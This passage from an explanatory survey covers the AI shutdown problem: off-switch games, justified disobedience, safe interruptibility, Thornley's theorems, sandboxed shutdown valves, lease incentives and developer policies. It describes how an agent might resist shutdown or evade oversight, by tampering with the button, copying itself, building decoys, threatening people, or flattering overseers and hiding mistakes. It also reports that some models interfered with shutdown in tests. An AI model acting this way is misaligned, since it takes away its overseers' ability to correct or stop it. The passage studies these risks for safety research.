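The incentive to defer therefore shrinks as the robot learns what its owner wants. A robot that is 99% sure and completely wrong has the same reason to bypass its overseer as one that is 99% sure and right, so the game offers little protection against a confidently mistaken system.

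Sometimes the system should trust its own judgment over a person's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's job is clear and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving.

A large possible harm can give even a confident robot a reason to defer. If a bad action does 500 units of harm instead of 10, a robot that is 99% sure still gains by deferring as long as the overseer's error rate is below about 34%. Designers could therefore preserve a reason to defer by making sure the robot never dismisses rare disasters. It also helps if overseers concentrate harder when more is at stake, as the humans in one version of the game do.

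In the original off-switch game, the overseer knows what the AI's proposed action is worth, but real overseers often don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives each side information that the other lacks. For example, a coding assistant might know that a program will run on its owner's computer when the owner doesn't. The owner could block a useful installation out of caution, so the assistant might serve the owner better by installing the program without asking. The paper finds that giving either side more information can make the AI defer more or less often, so telling overseers more about what a system is doing doesn't reliably strengthen the system's reason to wait for them.

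### When refusal is justified

People sometimes give bad orders, so a machine may do better by refusing some of them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that uses a person's orders as evidence of what the person wants, then does whatever seems best. The paper proves that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot of this kind does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and does better unless the person always gives the best possible order. For example, a self-driving car should yield to an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who turns on manual driving by accident.

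In simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. It eventually gained the most from disobeying the most erratic people, but it also took the longest to learn what those people wanted, because their orders were poor evidence of it.

These benefits depend on the robot's model. If the model leaves out something that people care about, the robot disobeys too often. Suppose a car's model covers speed and fuel but not travel sickness. If a passenger asks for a slower, longer route, the request seems like a mistake on both counts, so the car refuses. Irrelevant extra factors in the model make the robot more obedient, which is a safer error. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience in the meantime. They also found that one type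 of robot should almost always follow a person's first order, so if it is inclined to refuse that order, its model is probably missing something and it should obey.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) uses the example of a guide dog. If the handler says "forward" and a car is coming, a trained dog refuses to move. To do the same, a robot guide could keep a standing goal such as the handler's safety, work out what the handler wants now and how the handler plans to achieve it, and check the plan against the standing goal. If they conflict, the robot could suggest another route, ask a question or, if necessary, override the handler.

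When the dog refuses, it stands still. The strongest examples of justified disobedience are refusals of an order to act, which are very different from refusals of an order to stop. A robot could decline every dangerous order and still accept every shutdown. Mirsky's more ambitious examples go beyond refusing orders. A warehouse robot might break through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire, and a surgical robot might interrupt a human surgeon when it detects unexpected bleeding.

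Stopping can be dangerous, for example when a delivery robot is halfway across a road. But its designers can decide in advance that it should finish crossing before it stops, and they can test that rule. The rule is much narrower than a general permission to ignore stop commands that seem unwise. Similarly, a lock on the manual controls can keep a child in the car from taking over, without requiring the car to judge its driver.

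*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that machines make mistakes too, so operators shouldn't accept every refusal. Mirsky acknowledges that attackers could turn a machine's ability to disobey against the machine's own safeguards, and wants a second layer of protection around that ability, with human designers keeping ultimate control. Mirsky also proposes studying disobedience first in systems whose goals fully match those of their users. That is a sensible place to begin, but overseers need an override most when they can't be sure that the goals match.

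### How a learner comes to avoid interruptions

A system can learn by trial and error to avoid overrides, without any plan to resist them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and someone then has to switch the robot off and carry it in, so it earns nothing. The outdoor job therefore earns only 0.5 points on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important, because it treats the interruptions as part of the task.

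The bias can also make a robot seek interruptions. If a robot earns points for a full battery, and a person carries it indoors and puts it on a charger when it rains, it may learn to wait in the rain to be carried in.

Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Many methods estimate how much reward each action will lead to and update the estimate after every step. *Q-learning* moves its estimate towards

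reward now + γ × value of the best next action

while *Sarsa* moves its estimate towards

reward now + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight future rewards get. When an operator overrides the next action, Sarsa includes the forced action in its estimate, so it learns to value situations less if they tend to lead to overrides. Q-learning leaves out the forced action and computes its estimate as if the robot will take the best available action from that point on.

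Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is *safely interruptible*, meaning that overrides don't stop it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best if no more overrides were coming. Sarsa isn't, but it becomes so if, after an override, it updates its estimate using an action it would have chosen itself. In one of their examples, the agent can earn 1 point a step on a route where overrides happen or 0.9 on a route without them. If overrides are frequent enough, ordinary Sarsa learns to take the 0.9 route, while Q-learning still assigns a higher value to the 1-point route.

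To learn properly, the robot has to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if a stop command always works. The proof therefore requires the chance that a command takes effect to start below 1 and rise towards it. This is acceptable in a simulator, but an emergency stop that works, say, 90% of the time would be unacceptable on a real robot, even while it is learning.

It is also unclear how far the result extends. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists *policy gradient* methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, as not safely interruptible, though a simple change sometimes helps. Developers mostly use these methods to train language models by reinforcement learning. Orseau and Armstrong proved that even an idealised agent that can learn any environment with fixed computable rules could be safely interruptible. High intelligence therefore doesn't make resistance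 inevitable. But that agent is designed so that interruptions don't affect what it learns, whereas a language model can read about off switches and reason about them.

Orseau and Armstrong left open the problem of interruptions that a system knows about in advance. A robot that has to stop at 2 a.m. every night should prepare, for example by not leaving a pallet halfway up a shelf at 1:59. A robot that acts as if it will never be interrupted won't make these preparations.

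### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does useful work. Thornley proves three theorems about agents whose preferences follow a few fairly ordinary rules, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C.

According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. This assumes that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button and gives up nothing by doing so.

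An agent with no preference about the button would avoid both temptations, but the second theorem shows that this is hard to combine with usefulness. Suppose an agent searches for facts and prefers to find more of them. It could find 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Under Thornley's rules, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs. For example, if it is indifferent between finding 3 facts in a short life and 3 in a long one, it must prefer finding 4 in a long life to finding 3 in a short one. In the other 30 or more pairs, it has a reason to care whether someone presses the button.

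The third theorem links this problem to patience. An agent that would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. It could spend the whole day working on the shutdown button instead of looking for facts. A more patient agent will sacrifice even more, but designers can't simply remove that patience, because an agent needs it for any long project.

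Developers could try to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. An agent that loses points for blocking a person's way to the button may learn only not to block the way. It could still talk the person out of pressing the button, build a decoy or make a copy of itself that ignores the real one. Or it may learn a general dislike of tampering that is too weak to stop it when it finds an opportunity much larger than any it met in training.

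### No preference between long and short lives

Thornley has explored a different solution: dropping the rule that an agent can compare any two outcomes. People often can't. Someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none if the law firm adds $500 to its offer. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra $500 would have made them prefer law. Thornley calls this kind of missing preference a *preferential gap*.

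An agent could have such a gap between every short life and every long one and still prefer more facts to fewer between lives of the same length. It would then have a reason to work well while it runs, but extra facts would never give it a reason to run longer.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents on this principle. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could lengthen the game by stepping on a button. The training encouraged them to collect as many coins as they could in the time available and to make short and long games equally likely. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

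Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. In a game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, only the longer version leaves time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would press it no more often if the longer game offered a thousand coins.

How much a system loses by being neutral about how long it runs depends on its job. An agent that answers customers' questions may lose almost nothing, because its operators decide how long it runs. But a delivery robot keeps itself running longer by charging its battery and staying out of canals, so complete neutrality wouldn't make sense. Its designers would want it to avoid canals while staying neutral about the stop button, and it isn't obvious how to reward neutrality about the button without also rewarding neutrality about canals.

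### Putting the instruction above the task

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a version of the off-switch game in which the overseer reasons well but within limits. They prove that a robot stays under such a person's supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the person wants, rather than relying on a single best guess.

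They also find a problem with how developers collect people's preferences. Developers often show someone two answers from a language model and ask which is better. A person who can't compare them but has to choose may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The person then looks unreliable to a robot that learns from these choices, which gives the robot less reason to defer to them. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would remove this false evidence of unreliability.

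Benavoli and colleagues give the overseer's instruction about shutdown *lexical priority* over the task, meaning that it outranks the task as the first letter of a word outranks all the later ones in a dictionary. If the overseer says "shut down", no amount of successful work can make up for staying on. If the overseer says "don't shut down", the agent has equally strong reason to stay on, so it doesn't switch itself off to be safe. An ordinary penalty for disobeying is weaker, since a penalty of a million points no longer deters the agent if the task is worth a million and one. Benavoli and colleagues argue that lexical priority solves the shutdown problem in theory, but concede that such preferences would be hard for an AI to learn from data.

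Giving shutdown instructions absolute priority can also keep an agent from doing its task. If nothing matters as much as obeying a shutdown instruction, any improvement in the chance of obeying is worth more than the entire task, so the agent could spend all day checking whether it had missed a message. Designers would have to specify how much checking is enough, for example one check for a signed command before each action.

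### An agent that aims at its own shutdown

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers making shutdown an AI's main goal and useful work its second choice. A fairly weak AI can't reach the shutdown button, so it does the useful work instead. If the AI turns out to be dangerously capable, it reaches the button and switches itself off, even if nobody has noticed the danger.

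The AI would run inside two nested *sandboxes*, or closed computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability would let the AI break out of it and reach the shutdown button between the two. For instance, the designers could set up a public web page that triggers the shutdown when the AI visits it. An AI that gained free access to the internet could then achieve its main goal with one visit, and would have no reason to do anything else there. Puzzles about what other people are thinking could similarly detect an AI that was becoming good at manipulation.

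This is almost the reverse of Thornley's approach, which tries to remove any desire to cause a shutdown. Conitzer acknowledges that the AI might create other AI systems to make sure it stayed off, or delay its shutdown while it rearranged the world to guarantee success. It might choose a method of shutting down that destroyed much else. An AI that wanted people to switch it off could also threaten them until they did.

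People could also undermine the design. A company whose AI keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox until the AI does its job. Or the AI might work well for years and find a way to the button only after hospitals and power grids have come to depend on it. Conitzer presents the idea as a failsafe to add to other methods, and even then it works only if the designers have thought of every dangerous ability and provided an easy way to the button for each one.

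### Are the arguments for alarm complete?

Thorstad questions whether switching off an AI system that could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, would be as hard as people fear. Writers who think AI could cause such a catastrophe often argue that nobody could reliably switch off a dangerous system in time. Thorstad finds that each of several arguments for this view needs further assumptions or evidence.

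Survival helps with many goals, as the coffee example shows, but an agent may have several goals at once. If one of them is human welfare, the agent has a strong reason to stop when continuing would cause a catastrophe. The argument from self-preservation therefore works only if agents care very little about people, or if their other goals usually outweigh that concern.

Thorstad also argues that Thornley's theorems leave out the effect of a request. People rarely demand an emergency shutdown without a reason, so an agent that receives such a demand should conclude that continuing is riskier than it had thought. The agent may also care about following the request for its own sake. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to.

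Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 that a trained agent would probably favour staying on in some new situations, because most sets of goals that produce the right behaviour in training favour it there. They assumed that the agent is equally likely to learn any of those sets. Thorstad thinks this assumption is implausible, because current models carry lessons from one situation to another. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

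Some AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests, but Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to show that they would do so when continuing would cause a catastrophe.

The argument about requests is the most interesting of these, but it works only if the agent cares about human wishes and believes that the person asking is well informed. An overseer may be using the switch because one of these conditions is in doubt. Thorstad answers that an agent can be far from perfect and still meet this standard, just as a dog that sometimes disobeys still won't eat its owner. That is probably true of most flawed agents but not of the badly flawed ones, which are a large part of the reason for having a kill switch.

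A gap in an argument that the problem is hard doesn't show that the problem is easy. Most operators also need to stop an agent long before anyone's survival is at stake. An agent that would accept an override to save humanity might still resist one that would leave a routine task, such as a spreadsheet, unfinished.

### What a countdown does to the incentive

An expiry date reduces what a system can gain by resisting. Suppose each remaining step of work is worth 1 to the system, and resisting a permanent shutdown costs *c*, which covers the effort and the risk of getting caught. With *n* steps left, resistance gains *n*, so it pays only when

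*n* > *c*

If *c* is 50, an agent with 1,000 steps left has a reason to resist, but an agent with a 20-step lease doesn't.

A time limit on the override has a similar effect. If an overseer pauses the agent with 1,000 steps left for only 20 of them, accepting costs the agent 20 and resisting costs 50, so it should accept. But the agent has to believe that the pause will end. If it sees a 10% chance that the pause will become permanent, accepting costs it

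0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 118

and resisting pays again. Overseers who keep their promises about short pauses therefore make later pauses easier to impose.

Impatience works in much the same way as a short lease. If each step yields 1 and an agent values each step 10% less than the one before, an endless future is worth only 10 to it (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10), so it won't give up 50 to avoid a shutdown. Thornley considers impatient agents promising but points out that they are less useful, because they neglect anything whose benefits take a long time to arrive. A short lease may be a better compromise, since a patient agent can leave good notes for whoever continues the work.

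An agent with little time left can still have a strong reason to resist an override if most of a task's value comes at the end. Suppose finishing a report is worth 500 and needs only 5 more steps. The agent's reason to resist grows as it gets closer to finishing. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models took an order to stop because a budget was nearly spent as a reason to hurry. Rewarding each finished part of a task would weaken this motive, because the agent would have less to lose from a stop.

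An agent that cares about results after its lease ends could also start a helper or leave instructions for another agent, and so achieve its goal without resisting. Short leases do little to prevent this unless they also cover everything the agent creates.

Renewal complicates things further. Suppose an overseer renews a 20-step lease 95% of the time. At the start of a lease, the agent can expect to run for

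20 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 400 steps

An agent has good reason to accept an override if the overseer never renews the lease of an agent that has resisted one. With 20-step leases and a 95% chance of renewal, resisting gains the agent at most 20 steps and loses it an expected 380 later ones. But if the agent can raise the chance of renewal to 96%, perhaps by flattering the overseer or hiding a mistake, it can expect to run for 500 steps instead of 400 without touching the stop button.

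A short lease can lead the agent to try to influence the renewal decision instead of the stop button. Basing renewal on records that the agent can't alter would help prevent this. A fixed final date would also help, but during the last lease the overseer could no longer use the prospect of renewal to encourage good behaviour.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies have begun to write down how their models should respond to a shutdown. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to explain how its Claude models should behave and why, asks Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down during the current period of AI development. Claude may argue against a decision or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not resist by lying, sabotaging work or copying itself elsewhere.

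Part of Anthropic's reasoning resembles the off-switch game. Training is imperfect, so a model might have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct them. But in the off-switch game, the robot loses its reason to defer once it is surer than its overseer. Anthropic's constitution asks for a commitment to accept correction that would hold even then, because it does not depend on the model doubting its own judgement.

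The drawback of accepting overrides is that a model with good judgement would sometimes have to accept a mistaken shutdown. This seems acceptable while nobody can reliably tell such a model from one that is merely confident in its judgement. A mistaken shutdown of a useful model usually wastes time and money, and people can often turn the model back on.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent with five steps left in a report would therefore have to leave it unfinished if finishing it meant working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use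 a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Microsoft's ranking resembles the lexical priority that Benavoli and colleagues propose, but developers still have to instil it in the model through training. This brings back Thornley's doubts about whether a trained aversion to tampering is general and strong enough. The rules also have to specify whose shutdown commands count, because a model that accepts every shutdown command will also obey impostors.
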